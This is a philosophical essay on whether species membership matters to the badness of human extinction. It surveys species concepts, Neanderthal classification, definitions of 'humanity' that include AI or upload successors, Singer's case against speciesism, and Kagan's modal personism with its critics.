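# Does It Matter That the Survivors Are Human? Species Membership and the Badness of Human Extinction

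## What "Homo sapiens" and "humanity" refer to

Homo sapiens is a biological species, but biologists disagree about what a species is. Brigandt, in *Biological Species*, cites one count of 28 definitions, which biologists call species concepts. Most biologists and philosophers now accept several of these concepts and choose among them according to the work at hand. The choice can determine whether any species is dying out. The Alabama sturgeon, a fish, is a critically endangered species under one concept but part of a larger species that is in no danger under another.

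### Species concepts and the Neanderthals

The best-known concept defines a species as a group of populations that can breed with one another and do not breed with outsiders. Because breeding spreads genes through a group, the concept fits well with explanations of how one species becomes two, in which populations separated by a sea or a mountain range diverge until they can no longer interbreed. It does not apply to organisms that reproduce asexually, and its defenders admit that hybrids between species are common in plants and occur in some animals.

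Other biologists define species by ancestry. *Evolution of Homo in the Middle and Late Pleistocene* gives one version, in which a species is the smallest group that shares a pattern of descent and that biologists can tell apart from others. A third approach sorts organisms by how closely they resemble each other across a cluster of traits. Brigandt notes that biologists now use this approach mainly to classify specimens, not as a theory of what species are.

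Neanderthals are the hard case in deciding who counts as Homo sapiens. According to IFLScience, they lived in Eurasia, isolated from Homo sapiens for around 400,000 years, but the two interbred when Homo sapiens left Africa, and some people today carry Neanderthal DNA. If interbreeding is the test, the two groups look like one species. *Neanderthals are Homo sapiens* (2026), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, draws that conclusion, and the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks agrees. *Delineating species in the speciation continuum* also favours it, on the ground that genes flowed more or less freely while the two groups were in contact.

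Some interbreeding cannot by itself show that there was only ever one species, because distinct species also hybridize. Darwin knew of crosses between distinct forms whose offspring ranged from sterile to more fertile than their parents. *Harmonizing hybridization dissonance in conservation* explains that he took this as an argument against using fertility to separate species. *Were Neanderthals and Homo sapiens ‘good species’?* accepts the new genetic evidence but concludes that it does not yet justify merging the two into one species.

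The case for two species is stronger on descent and anatomy. Svante Pääbo's team compared about 380 base pairs of Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, with the same stretch in people from around the world. *Human dispersal into East Eurasia* reports that all the modern humans fell into one cluster and the Neanderthal fell outside it. The rest of the genome separates the two groups less cleanly, since some living people have Neanderthal ancestors. *On the antiquity of language* lists several differences in the Neanderthal skeleton, including a long, low braincase at least as large as ours, a projecting face without a chin, and a stocky, powerful build. It also mentions a child's skeleton from Portugal that some researchers read as a hybrid. Meneganzin and Stringer (2024) favor two species in *Homo sapiens, Neanderthals and Speciation Complexity in Palaeoanthropology*.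 According to the Natural History Museum, part of their reason is that researchers need the distinction to make progress on our own origins.

Ethics has become part of this dispute. *Why Evolution Is True* argues that if Neanderthals were alive today, people would think it insulting and racist to call them another species. *Delineating species in the speciation continuum* says the classification is an ethically important decision too, and that non-scientists might have a say in it. This is a problem for the membership claim, the view that an individual counts for more because it belongs to Homo sapiens. If we draw the boundary of the species partly by asking whom it would be wrong to leave out, we cannot then cite the boundary as an independent reason for favouring those inside it. The membership claim survives this problem for now, because every disputed individual is long dead and nobody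 alive falls near the line. The problem could return if our descendants diverge.

### A kind or an individual

Philosophers also dispute what sort of thing a species is, and the answer bears directly on extinction. On the older account, a species is a kind, like gold. Anything with the right atomic structure is gold, whatever its history. If Homo sapiens is a kind, any organism with the right properties belongs to it, even one that arose on another planet and shares no ancestor with us.

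Nobody has found the right properties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Species* explains why. A trait that every member of a species now has may vanish from some later member through mutation or chance. Related species inherit the same traits from common ancestors, and unrelated species in similar habitats evolve them separately. Speciation is usually so gradual that there is no principled point at which to say a new species began. Reason and moral agency don't define the species any better than anatomy does, because a human being can be born without either and still be a member of Homo sapiens. Being a person (having self-awareness, reason and a sense of one's own future) is therefore a different property from being a member of the species, even if the people we know have both.

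The biologist Michael Ghiselin, in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974), proposed that a species is instead an individual, as a single organism or a business firm is. The name of a species is then a proper name. The species has no instances or defining properties, and organisms are parts of it, much as cells are parts of a body. Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, also holds that species are historical entities with a place in space and time. He argues that natural selection makes a rare trait common only if parents pass it on to offspring over many generations, which requires an unbroken causal chain between those generations. Since species are what evolves by selection, each must be connected in space and time. On this account, our perfect doubles on the distant planet are not Homo sapiens, just as a stranger who looks exactly like a couple's son is not their son.

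Most biologists agree with Ghiselin and Hull that species are individuals. Philosophers are more divided. Crane, in *On the Metaphysics of Species*, finds the standard arguments for this view uncompelling, although she grants that certain species concepts entail it. Richard Boyd defended a looser notion of kind, on which members of a species tend to share a cluster of properties, none of them essential. They share these properties because interbreeding, common development and a common environment keep producing the cluster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these mechanisms also vary within a species, and that biologists fall back on genealogy to explain why the varying organisms belong together. Brigandt complains that those who call species individuals have never said what makes a species the same individual across evolutionary time. He is among those who think a species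 can be both a kind and an individual.

### When a species ends

A species, understood as an individual lineage, can end when its last member dies. Under the orthodox convention of phylogenetic systematics, now the standard way of classifying by descent, it also ends when it splits into two daughter species, even though nobody dies. Suppose settlers on another planet lost contact with Earth and in time became a separate species. Under the convention, Homo sapiens would have ended, and everyone on Earth would belong to a new species without having changed in any way. Biologists who reject the convention could say that the people on Earth were still Homo sapiens. On the phylogenetic approach, change along a line that never splits does not create a new species, however large the change, so our remote descendants might be unrecognisable to us and still belong to Homo sapiens.

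A kind, by contrast, has no lifespan. If every atom of gold vanished, there would be no gold, but gold would not have died. A kind goes extinct when nothing has the relevant properties any longer. This can happen because its members die or because their living descendants slowly change, whether or not the lineage splits. Extinction of a kind is also reversible in principle, because new organisms with the right properties would be members. A broken lineage is much harder to resume, so the dispute matters to any plan to recreate humans from stored genomes.

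These consequences raise some difficulty for the species-value claim, the view that the existence of Homo sapiens is good in itself, apart from the good of its members. If a split can end the species while every person lives on exactly as before, a defender of the claim must either regret the split or explain why this kind of ending doesn't matter. I suspect few people would regret it, even among those who care deeply about the species.

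### What writers on extinction mean by "humanity"

The word "humanity" is looser still. In its dictionary sense it means all living human beings, so in this sense humanity goes extinct when the last Homo sapiens dies. Philosophers who write about extinction often mean something else. In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Nick Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" and explicitly not as the biological species. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord ties the word to humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, but he says it should also include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

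The two definitions are not equivalent, though Finneron-Burns (2024) treats them as closely related in *‘Humanity’*. Both exclude intelligent aliens, but they differ on other cases. If we died out and an intelligent species later evolved from raccoons, it would count as humanity on Bostrom's definition because it would be intelligent life that originated on Earth. Ord's extension would not clearly cover it, because we would not have given rise to it. A highly intelligent machine that we built but that could not respond to moral reasons would also meet Bostrom's definition but not Ord's.

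Finneron-Burns describes possible futures and asks whether humanity has survived in them. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but cannot rebuild the population. The species survives, and a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, would rank this future above extinction as long as the survivors' lives were good. Finneron-Burns expects most of us to ask what the point is, and Bostrom himself counts a small population in a miserable existence as an existential catastrophe. On her picture, humanity is like a forest, which outlasts each of its trees only while new ones replace them. She admits that no sharp number separates humanity from a remnant, just as nobody can say how many trees a forest needs.

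In the Stupid Virus thought experiment, an infection takes away everyone's ability to reason, and Homo sapiens lives on without complex language, art or science. Derek Parfit described people for whom the arts, the sciences and progress towards a just world matter most. Finneron-Burns points out that such people should not prefer this future to extinction. In her view, human extinction seems uniquely bad because of the attributes that would disappear, not because Homo sapiens is inherently better.

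Hell on Earth is a future in which every human life is wretched, for example because of climate catastrophe or a worldwide tyranny. Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value (value for its own sake), and that this gives us reason to keep humanity flourishing, not to prolong it in misery. Finneron-Burns finds two readings of this. Flourishing may be part of what humanity is, so that humanity ends when flourishing does, or it may be what gives humanity its value, so that humanity continues but loses that value. On both readings, Frick should accept that extinction would not be bad in such a world, so this judgement doesn't depend on which way we use the word "humanity".

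In her last case, replacement, Homo sapiens is gone, and uploads (human minds transferred to computers) or conscious artificial intelligences carry on. They reason, make discoveries, have a culture and flourish, perhaps more than we do, because they don't get diseases and need to work less. Taken literally, the definitions classify the four futures as follows.

| Future | Homo sapiens | Humanity (Bostrom) | Humanity (Ord) | Humanity (Finneron-Burns) |
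|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Man Standing | survives | survives | survives | ended |
| Stupid Virus | survives | ended | ended | ended |
| Hell on Earth | survives | survives | survives | ended |
| Replacement | ended | survives | survives, if the successors are moral agents | ended |

Finneron-Burns ultimately defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and the final column follows from this definition. She concludes from it that intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than humans going extinct, so efforts to reduce existential risk should aim to preserve human beings as well as their abilities.

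The definition alone cannot support that conclusion. Bostrom and Finneron-Burns can agree on every fact about the replacement case and differ only over whether to call the result the end of humanity. Bostrom could accept her definition and still say that something at least as good had followed humanity's end. Someone else could accept Bostrom's definition and still grieve that humanity had gone on without any humans in it. The claim that one future is "no better" than the other is true by definition if it means only that humanity survives in neither, but it needs a premise about value if it ranks them by how good they are.

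Finneron-Burns recognizes that anyone who includes human bodies in the definition still has to explain why they are important. Her diagnosis of the Stupid Virus makes this harder, because it attributes the badness of extinction to the loss of certain attributes, and those attributes survive in the replacement case. She turns to Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Whether humans or machines do the thinking and composing doesn't matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but it may matter to us because we feel a kinship with our own kind.

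This premise gives humans an agent-relative reason to want human beings in the future, meaning a reason that holds for us because of our relation to other humans. It does not make a world of flourishing successors as bad as an empty one. A mother can care more for her own child than for a stranger's without thinking that the stranger's child might as well not exist. To conclude that the two worlds are equally bad, Finneron-Burns would have to add that the successors' flourishing does not matter to us at all, which does not follow from kinship.

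Kinship also doesn't follow species boundaries very closely. Someone who felt it towards a living Neanderthal, or towards great-grandchildren whom taxonomists had by convention classified as a new species, would be responding to descent and likeness. Finneron-Burns restricts "human" to Homo sapiens because the other species in the genus Homo are extinct. The premise she takes from Williams gives her no reason to keep the word that narrow if a related species appeared.

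## Singer's argument that species membership does not count

The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known argument against the membership claim in the 1970s. He was writing about the animals that people eat and experiment on, but his argument applies to any non-human being with interests, including any non-human persons who might come after us.

### What "speciesism" means

Richard Ryder, a clinical psychologist in Oxford, coined the word "speciesism" in 1970. According to Hopster's *Science and Speciesism* (2022), he thought of it in the bath. He used it as the title of a leaflet that circulated around the Oxford colleges, and Singer, then a graduate student, saw a copy.

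Ryder (2020), in *Speciesism*, defines speciesism in a broad and a restricted sense. In the broad sense, it is the belief that the human species is inherently superior and so has rights or privileges that other sentient animals lack. In the restricted sense, that belief is speciesist only if it rests on the species difference alone. Someone who ranks humans above pigs because humans can reason is a speciesist in the broad sense but not in the restricted one.

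The leaflet drew on the blurred boundaries between species. Ryder pointed out that lions and tigers can interbreed, and asked whether the offspring of a gorilla and a professor of biology would belong in a cage or a cradle. He also imagined the capture of a last surviving Neanderthal, and wondered whether we would offer it a seat at the United Nations or put electrodes in its brain. These questions are unsettling, but a blurred boundary can still matter. Nobody can name the moment when a child becomes an adult, yet we have reason to treat children and adults differently.

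In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer defines speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Calling it a prejudice already condemns it, so someone who gives extra weight to human interests and thinks she has good reason to do so will deny that she is a speciesist. Singer therefore needs an argument that she has no good reason.

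### Equal consideration of interests

Singer set out this argument in an essay, *All Animals Are Equal* (1974), and gave the same title to the opening chapter of *Animal Liberation*. The chapter starts from equality among humans. Singer reads "all humans are equal" as a prescription about how to treat people. As a description it would be false, because people differ in strength, intelligence, moral capacity and even in how much pleasure and pain they can feel. Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves, made the same point when he wrote that talent is no measure of a person's rights, and that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the lord of anyone else.

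The argument then runs as follows.

1. Like interests deserve equal weight, unless there is a morally relevant difference between the beings who have them.
2. Race and sex are not morally relevant differences, because they have no bearing on how bad it is for someone to suffer.
3. Species has no bearing on this either.
4. So like interests deserve equal weight, whatever the species of the beings who have them.

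Singer argues that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Kicking a stone along the road does not harm its interests, because it has none, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. Equal consideration of interests does not require equal treatment. Concern for children in America requires us to teach them to read, while concern for pigs may require no more than food, room to run and the company of other pigs. But similar interests must count equally, so if a man and a pig are both in pain, the pig's pain is worse and there is only one dose of painkiller, the pig should get it.

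An opponent can accept everything Singer says about human equality, including that it does not depend on talent, and still resist his conclusion by saying that equality depends on our all being human. Singer responds by asking why common species should be a reason to give someone's pain more weight if common race is not. This is harder to answer if species are lineages, as most biologists think, because belonging to Homo sapiens is then a matter of ancestry, which we tell racists to ignore.

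Equal consideration does not make all killing equally wrong. In a 2009 article that Hopster quotes, Singer says that pain is equally bad whoever feels it, but that the loss in death depends on how aware the victim was of existing over time and on the quality of life it would have had. Most adult humans have plans and hopes that death cuts short, and a mouse presumably does not. In the latest edition of *Animal Liberation*, Singer adds that one might also count family ties and the fear that a killing spreads among other people.

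None of these considerations depends on species. A member of another species with our self-awareness and prospects would lose as much by dying as we would. Singer thinks that persons usually have more at stake when their lives are in danger, but he does not give an interest extra weight because a person has it, so his view is not, strictly speaking, personism, which holds that persons count for more than other sentient beings, whatever their species.

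### Humans with severe cognitive impairments

People who defend human superiority usually appeal to a capacity, such as reason, language or moral responsibility. The standard reply is that some humans lack it. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham observed that a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant. Infants are a weaker example because most will grow into persons, so Singer and others rely on humans with severe and permanent cognitive impairments.

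If the defender sets the standard at the reasoning of an ordinary adult, these humans fall below it along with the animals. If she lowers the standard until every human meets it, perhaps to the capacity to feel pain, then pigs and dogs meet it too. There is no capacity that all humans have and all other animals lack. Biologists have similarly failed to find any trait that every member of the species must have.

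Anyone who accepts this must give some animals more protection or some humans less, unless species membership counts in itself. Singer wants to raise the standing of animals. He says if we base the right to life on certain mental capacities, an animal that has them to a higher degree than some humans must have a right to life at least as strong as theirs. Shelly Kagan would avoid the choice through modal personism, which counts what an individual could have been.

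The argument works against people who say that humans matter more because of what humans can do, but not against someone who says that species membership counts in itself, because she never claimed that all humans share a special capacity. Singer's only argument against her is the comparison with race.

Her best case may be a thought experiment that teachers use with Singer's chapter. A pill that gives normal human intelligence can go to either a pig or a human whose cognitive abilities are no greater than the pig's. Both would benefit equally, and nobody else would be affected. On Singer's view it makes no difference who gets the pill, but many people would give it to the human, because it would cure a disability in the human and merely enhance a healthy pig. That judgement uses species as the standard for what counts as a disability, but it gives no special place to Homo sapiens, since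 someone who reasons this way should also prefer curing a brain-damaged pig to enhancing a healthy one.

### Steinbock on capacities and special care

Steinbock (1978), in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, objects that we treat animals differently because they lack capacities that bear on how we should treat them, not just because they have fur and feathers. Humans can be responsible for what they do. They can also act simply because they recognize that someone else is in pain, so we can reason with people who harm us, whereas we can only get rid of rats that bite our children. Humans also want to pursue purposes of their own, which is why slavery is an affront to a human being even when the owner is kind, and cannot be one to a horse.

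Singer agrees that different capacities can call for different treatment. Steinbock makes the stronger claim that the interests of beings with these capacities count for more. She denies that this commits her to ranking humans by intelligence, because a minimum level can serve as a cut-off.

Steinbock also finds a tension in Singer's view of killing. He grants that it is reasonable to value a normal human life above an animal's. But people need freedom from suffering to use the capacities that make their lives valuable, so Steinbock concludes that human suffering should count for more as well. Singer can accept much of this. Pain that ruins a woman's work and friendships harms her in more ways than the same pain harms a mouse, so the two do not have like interests at stake. Singer and Steinbock still disagree about pains without such effects, but her argument gives no reason to put the human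 first in those cases.

She doubts that anyone will find a morally relevant difference that would justify experimenting on a chimpanzee instead of a severely impaired human with less capacity for reasoning and responsibility. She appeals to feeling. We feel a special obligation to members of our own species who cannot survive without care, and when we see them we think that we could have been born like that. She admits that her horror at experiments on them may not be a moral emotion. Even so, she thinks it cannot be wrong to give them special care, just as it is not racist to give special care to members of one's own race while meeting one's obligations to everyone else.

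Neither part of her argument supports the membership claim. The capacities she lists are roughly those of a person, and she allows that chimpanzees who have learned a language might be capable of altruism. Successors who were responsible for their actions, could deal fairly with others and wanted to direct their own lives would have the same privileged position as us. Her appeal to special care is a form of the partiality claim, the view that humans have agent-relative reasons to favour their own species. It gives humans a reason to look after humans, but it doesn't make a human life matter more than a successor's.

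### Whether the comparison with racism fails

Carl Cohen called the comparison between speciesism and racism a category mistake in 1986, arguing that species differ in morally relevant ways and races do not. Hopster replies that this misreads Singer, who allows for such differences and asks only that interests count equally when they are very similar.

Director (2020), in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, raises a different objection, to the charge of prejudice. As Director reconstructs the argument, Singer holds that racism and speciesism are both prejudices, so anyone who rejects one must reject the other. Director counts a belief as a prejudice if the believer is irrational about it, dismisses or culpably ignores the evidence, and has bad intentions. Two people are epistemic peers if they are about equally able, informed and sincere on a question. If I know that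 my opponent is my peer, I cannot consistently regard her as prejudiced. Director lists more than twenty philosophers who defend speciesism or hold views that entail it, and argues that some of them must be the peers of its critics. If so, speciesism is not always a prejudice, and a person can consistently reject racism and accept speciesism.

One reply is that speciesists are less sincere than their opponents, since their view allows them to go on eating meat. Director answers that philosophers often defend what they would like to be true, and that Kagan agreed with Singer for almost forty years before changing his mind. The list's inclusion of Steinbock is open to question. Director defines speciesism as favouring humans because of their species, but most of Steinbock's case rests on capacities.

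Racists are a harder case for the argument. In 1907 the philosopher Hastings Rashdall wrote that races with higher capacities have a right to more than equal consideration, and he presumably had critics as able and well informed as he was. Director doubts that there were ever real peers on both sides of this question, but accepts that if there were, the racists among them were mistaken without being prejudiced.

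This concession shows that the objection affects little of Singer's argument. Even if Rashdall was sincere and had weighed the evidence available in 1907, his view was false, because a person's race has no bearing on how much her suffering matters. That reason doesn't depend on Rashdall's state of mind, so Singer can make the same claim about species without accusing anyone of prejudice. Director's argument counts against Singer's definition of speciesism and against using the word as an insult. It doesn't weaken the premise that species is irrelevant, and Director says that other arguments against speciesism may succeed.

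### What follows for extinction

Suppose that Homo sapiens dies out and non-human persons live on, with lives as long and as good as ours would have been. If similar interests count equally across species, species membership gives us no reason to prefer the human future. This doesn't make it acceptable to replace anyone, because the people who died would have had the same interest in living as people have now, and their deaths would be just as bad.

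Singer's reasons for preventing extinction are consistent with his view that species membership does not count. In an August 2013 article, Beckstead, Singer and Wage say that the painful deaths of billions of people would be very bad, but that the absence of future generations would be by far the worst thing. They ask readers to imagine that the Toba eruption, about 70,000 years ago, had killed all our ancestors. They say the deaths and suffering at the time would have been trivial compared with the loss of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived since and everything they achieved.

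The authors argue that a good life benefits the person who gets it, although many people think that nobody loses anything by never existing. They give the case of a woman who knows that any child she conceives in the next few months will have several painful diseases and die very young. Conceiving would be bad for that child, so existence can harm someone. If it could harm people but never benefit them, having children would always be wrong, because there is always some risk of misery and nothing would offset it. The reasoning would be the same for a child of any species.

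Singer and his co-authors do use the words "our species" in the closing paragraph, where they regret the end of an evolutionary story that has produced intelligent life and could lead to much greater moral and intellectual progress. They also look forward to vast numbers of "human beings living rich and fulfilling lives". But their reasons are the lives, the knowledge and the progress, all of which successors could supply. They do not discuss successors, so the article shows only that they gave no reason that depends on the species. It is not evidence that Singer would be indifferent between the two futures.

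The same is true of de Lazari-Radek and Singer's *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), which considers the prior existence view, that we should count only beings who exist already or will exist whatever we do. They argue that someone who finds this view plausible might still be wrong, and so should give some weight to possible future lives, say 10 per cent of the weight of a similar present life. Another 100 billion lives would then count for as much as 10 billion present ones, more than the number of people now alive. This calculation depends on how many lives there would be and how good they are.

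Equal consideration also applies to farmed animals, which the 2013 article leaves out. Humans raise and kill tens of billions of land animals a year, many of them in miserable conditions. If their suffering counts equally with ours, it counts against any human future that continues the practice. Other things being equal, a future of successors who were no happier than us but did not farm animals would be better than ours.

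Singer's argument does not by itself refute the species-value claim. Equal consideration is a rule for weighing interests, and a species has no interests of its own because it cannot suffer, though its members can. The species could still have value, since people value paintings and languages for their own sake without thinking they can suffer. Someone could weigh every interest as Singer recommends and still think the world better for having Homo sapiens in it. To rule this out, Singer's argument needs the further premise that only the interests of sentient beings, and how well their lives go, have final value. The species would then be good only for what it does for sentient individuals, and successors who did as much for them would be as good.

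Utilitarians who think welfare is the only thing good in itself accept this premise, and Singer writes in that tradition. He bases equal consideration on Bentham's rule that each is to count for one, and says that if a being can neither suffer nor enjoy anything, there is nothing to take into account. Other opponents of speciesism need not agree. Tom Regan also condemned speciesism, but he rejected utilitarianism and defended the rights of individual animals.

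Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, distinguishes those who want there to be more flourishing lives from those, such as G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, who think that humanity itself, in whatever sense they mean, is valuable and that we should conserve it. Cohen and Frick could accept Singer's whole argument about pigs and still deny that an equally happy population of successors would make up for the loss of humanity.

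## Modal personism: counting those who could have been persons

Singer's case against the membership claim depends on the premise that species doesn't affect how much an interest counts. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics reports that Shelly Kagan, a moral philosopher at Yale, began to doubt that premise while teaching a course that included Singer's writings on animals. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Kagan (2015) argues that Singer has not shown speciesism to be a mere prejudice, and that most people are not speciesists. He thinks most of us accept modal personism, the view that a being counts for more if it is a person or could have been one. He is not confident that anyone can defend the view adequately, and claims only that it deserves further thought.

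### Intuition and prejudice

Singer holds that only a pain's intensity and duration matter. Kagan's counterexample is a pair of prisoners who are equally miserable for equally long, one innocent and the other serving a just sentence for a horrible crime. Kagan thinks the innocent prisoner's suffering deserves more weight, although it feels no worse. If it matters whether the sufferer deserves the pain, it may also matter whether the sufferer is human, and Singer needs an argument that it does not.

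Ross (2020), in *Five Misguided Attempts to Defend Speciesism*, replies that we would free the innocent prisoner even if he liked prison and the guilty one was miserable. On this reading, the example shows that guilt affects whom we should release, not whose suffering counts for more. Ross also points out that Kagan does not supply the further step he needs to move from a claim about guilt to one about species.

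Kagan then asks what makes a belief a prejudice. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* quotes his answer, that a prejudiced person relies on evidence she would not otherwise consider adequate. Racists and sexists cite supposed differences in intelligence or character, which they keep believing on evidence they would reject in other factual matters. A speciesist may instead find it intuitively clear that human interests count for more. If she also gives weight to her intuitions on other moral questions, she is not applying a double standard.

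This defence would also excuse the Pure Racists, an example Ross borrows from Gerald Lang. They say that skin colour alone settles who belongs in their moral community, and they make no claims about anyone's abilities. Kagan accepts this, but says that actual racists do not argue this way. Ross suspects that racists avoid bare appeals to intuition because society condemns racism, and that speciesists make them because society does not condemn speciesism. Kagan's argument therefore shows at most that a speciesist need not be careless with evidence, and it does not show that species matters.

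### Singer's reply and Jaquet's alternative

In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer (2016) objects that Kagan misconstrues both his argument and the principle of equal consideration. As Ross reports the reply, slave traders did wrong because they were indifferent to the interests of Africans, not because they had low standards of evidence. Speciesism is likewise bad because it fails to give interests the weight they deserve.

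The principle says that like interests deserve equal weight, and the dispute is about what "like" means. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Jaquet reads Kagan as posing a dilemma. If two interests are alike when they contribute equally to the well-being of those who have them, the prisoners are a counterexample to the principle. If interests are alike only when they match in every morally relevant respect, the principle avoids the counterexample but leaves open whether species is one of those respects, so Singer would be assuming his conclusion.

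Singer says that by equal interests he means equal contributions to well-being. He says he can also explain why we punish the guilty, since punishment deters crime and anyone who counts all interests equally must count those of future victims. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, because Kagan's intuition is that deserved suffering matters less, and nobody who gives equal weight to equal interests can agree with that. Many people also give extra weight to the worst off, and think parents should give extra weight to their own children.

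Jaquet adds that Singer's principle begs the question, since a speciesist by definition denies that equal interests always count equally. Singer supports the principle independently by reading human equality as a prescription. But a principle covering only human interests would explain human equality just as well, and it would not require giving pigs' interests equal weight.

Jaquet nevertheless thinks speciesism is wrong, and offers an argument of his own.

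1. Equal interests deserve equal consideration if the beings who have them differ only in merely biological ways.
2. Being human is a merely biological property.
3. So the equal interests of humans and non-humans deserve equal consideration.

A merely biological property is a feature of the body, such as skin colour or eye colour, that entails nothing about the mind. The prisoners are not a counterexample, because guilt depends on what someone intended and did. Parenthood looks like a harder case, but the social bond justifies parents in favouring their children. Jaquet asks us to imagine a couple with one biological and one adopted child, and says it would be wrong to favour the biological child merely because of the biological tie.

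This is a better argument against the membership claim than Singer's, because someone can accept the first premise before making up her mind about species. The second premise fits the account of species as lineages, since a being's ancestry does not determine what kind of mind it has. A speciesist can still reject the first premise, but she must then explain why this one biological fact matters when skin colour does not. The argument does not affect personism, the view that persons count for more whatever their species, because reason and self-awareness are psychological properties.

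### From persons to those who could have been persons

Kagan thinks that most people who seem to favour humans really favour persons. His example is Superman. According to Practical Ethics' report of the lecture version of the argument, nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species.

The example shows that people can give full weight to someone who is not human. Being human may still matter to them, since they could give full weight to all persons and also to all humans. To test whether it does, we need cases involving humans who are not persons.

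Plain personism implies that the pain of a woman too severely impaired to be a person counts for no more than the same pain in an animal with similar mental capacities. Yet many people think it would be worse to experiment on her than on the animal. Kagan tries to preserve this judgement without appealing to species. He proposes that the woman has a higher moral status because, unlike the animal, she could have been a person if her early development had gone normally. Her interests would therefore matter more than the animal's equal interests.

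Modal personhood comes in degrees, which Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, explains in terms of possible worlds, or complete ways things might have gone. Someone's modal personhood is stronger the more closely the actual world resembles the nearest world in which she is a person. A man who lost his reason in a car crash is a strong modal person because a world without the crash would be very much like ours. Lloyd's dog Fido is a very weak one because he would be a person only in a world where, for example, a genetic therapy had already given dogs advanced mental capacities.

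Genetic impairments are a harder case. If a woman could not have existed with a different genome, and hers ruled out reason, then she could not have been a person. McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, reports that Kagan would give such a woman no higher status than a comparable animal, though he doubts that a small genetic change would have produced somebody else. In *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019), Kagan leans towards rejecting the idea that people could not have had different genomes. If they could have, most humans with genetic impairments would be strong modal persons too.

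Jaquet's argument may also threaten modal personism. The impaired woman and the animal have similar minds, but they differ in how their bodies could have developed. Kagan could answer that this difference is not merely biological, because it concerns the kind of mind she could have had. But Jaquet treats a difference as merely biological if it entails nothing about the minds individuals actually have, and this one entails nothing about hers.

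### Infants, foetuses and dogs

McMahan calls Kagan's arguments the best defence so far of the moral significance of being human, but doubts that many impaired humans could have been persons. On his account, each of us is essentially an embodied mind, a being with the capacity for consciousness. Anything that never has this capacity could not have been one of us, so an anencephalic infant, born without the parts of the brain that support consciousness, could not have been a person. Most severely impaired adults, McMahan says, lost the physical basis for personhood before they became conscious, so they could not have been persons either. He admits that this account of identity is controversial. Those who think we are human organisms, and so existed before we were conscious, can reject the objection.

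McMahan's next objection, which does not depend on his account of identity, concerns Kagan's official definition of a modal person. The definition covers only those who could have been persons but no longer can be. On Kagan's assumptions, an anencephalic infant qualifies, but a healthy newborn does not, because she can still become a person. McMahan finds it impossible to believe that the anencephalic infant has the higher status. Kagan can avoid this ranking, since he allows that a non-person with a sufficiently higher level of cognition may matter more than a modal person. But it would still be arbitrary to give weight to a potential that someone has lost and none to a potential that she still has.

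Kagan considers widening the definition to include potential persons, with status depending partly on how close someone is to being a person. But a foetus late in pregnancy is closer to being a person, in this sense, than an adult who will never be one. McMahan argues that a late abortion might then be more seriously wrong than killing a severely impaired adult whose care had become a burden. He thinks most people would find that highly counterintuitive.

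The wider definition also lets in some animals. Suppose scientists could give a dog genes that made it grow new brain tissue, so that over several years it became a person as gradually as a child does. DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, argues that it would still be the same dog, just as each of us is the same individual as a newborn who was not yet a person. Once the technique existed, any normal dog could become a person, or could have become one. Dogs would then outrank both animals that no therapy could transform and any humans whose original genetic constitution was so compromised that they could never have been persons.

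One reply is that a child's potential is intrinsic, while the dog's has to come from outside. McMahan thinks this difference is only a matter of degree. Ross makes a similar point about acorns, which need water and sunlight from outside to become oaks. DeGrazia allows that Kagan might accept the result about dogs. That would be consistent, but modal personism would then give humans a special place only while nobody has the technology to turn other animals into persons.

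### Why a lost possibility should matter

DeGrazia also questions whether possibilities can affect status at all. If a football kicker narrowly misses a field goal, his team's fans may regret it more than a hopeless attempt, but the team gets no points for what he could have done. Similarly, we can regret that an accident prevented someone from becoming a person without thinking that the lost possibility raises his status. DeGrazia imagines two infants without cerebral hemispheres, neither of whom will ever be conscious. The first infant's defect arose in the womb, while the second's is due to genes that we are to assume he could not have lacked. Modal personism ranks the first above the second, and DeGrazia thinks the theory would need strong independent support before we accepted this ranking.

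Kagan concedes that he would be more comfortable with a rationale for modal personism that went beyond brute intuition. Roberts, in *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, doubts that he will find one. Smolkin is more hopeful. In *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, he rejects Kagan's account of prejudice and his argument that most people are not speciesists, but tries to motivate and defend the best version of modal personism. He raises further problems that he thinks are harder to answer.

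Lloyd credits Smolkin with a rationale based on luck. A woman who loses her ability to reason in a crash has had terrible luck, and it seems wrong that the crash should also make her pain matter much less. Her moral status should therefore reflect what she would have been if the crash hadn't happened.

This rationale works only if how bad someone's luck is depends on how close they came to getting the good they missed. Lloyd tests this with two poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before she was born, while the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but she has no stronger claim to help. We may think a near miss is worse because it usually causes regret and annoyance. Lloyd imagines a stoical office worker who misses Bill Gates handing out hundred-dollar bills because she is out buying coffee. If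 she feels no regret, she seems no worse off than if he had never come.

The appeal to luck also fails to explain an asymmetry in Kagan's theory. A dog that had human mental capacities because of a genetic fluke would deserve the same standing as a human with those capacities, and Kagan agrees. So good luck can raise an individual's status a great deal, but on his theory bad luck does not lower it much. Kagan calls this asymmetry puzzling.

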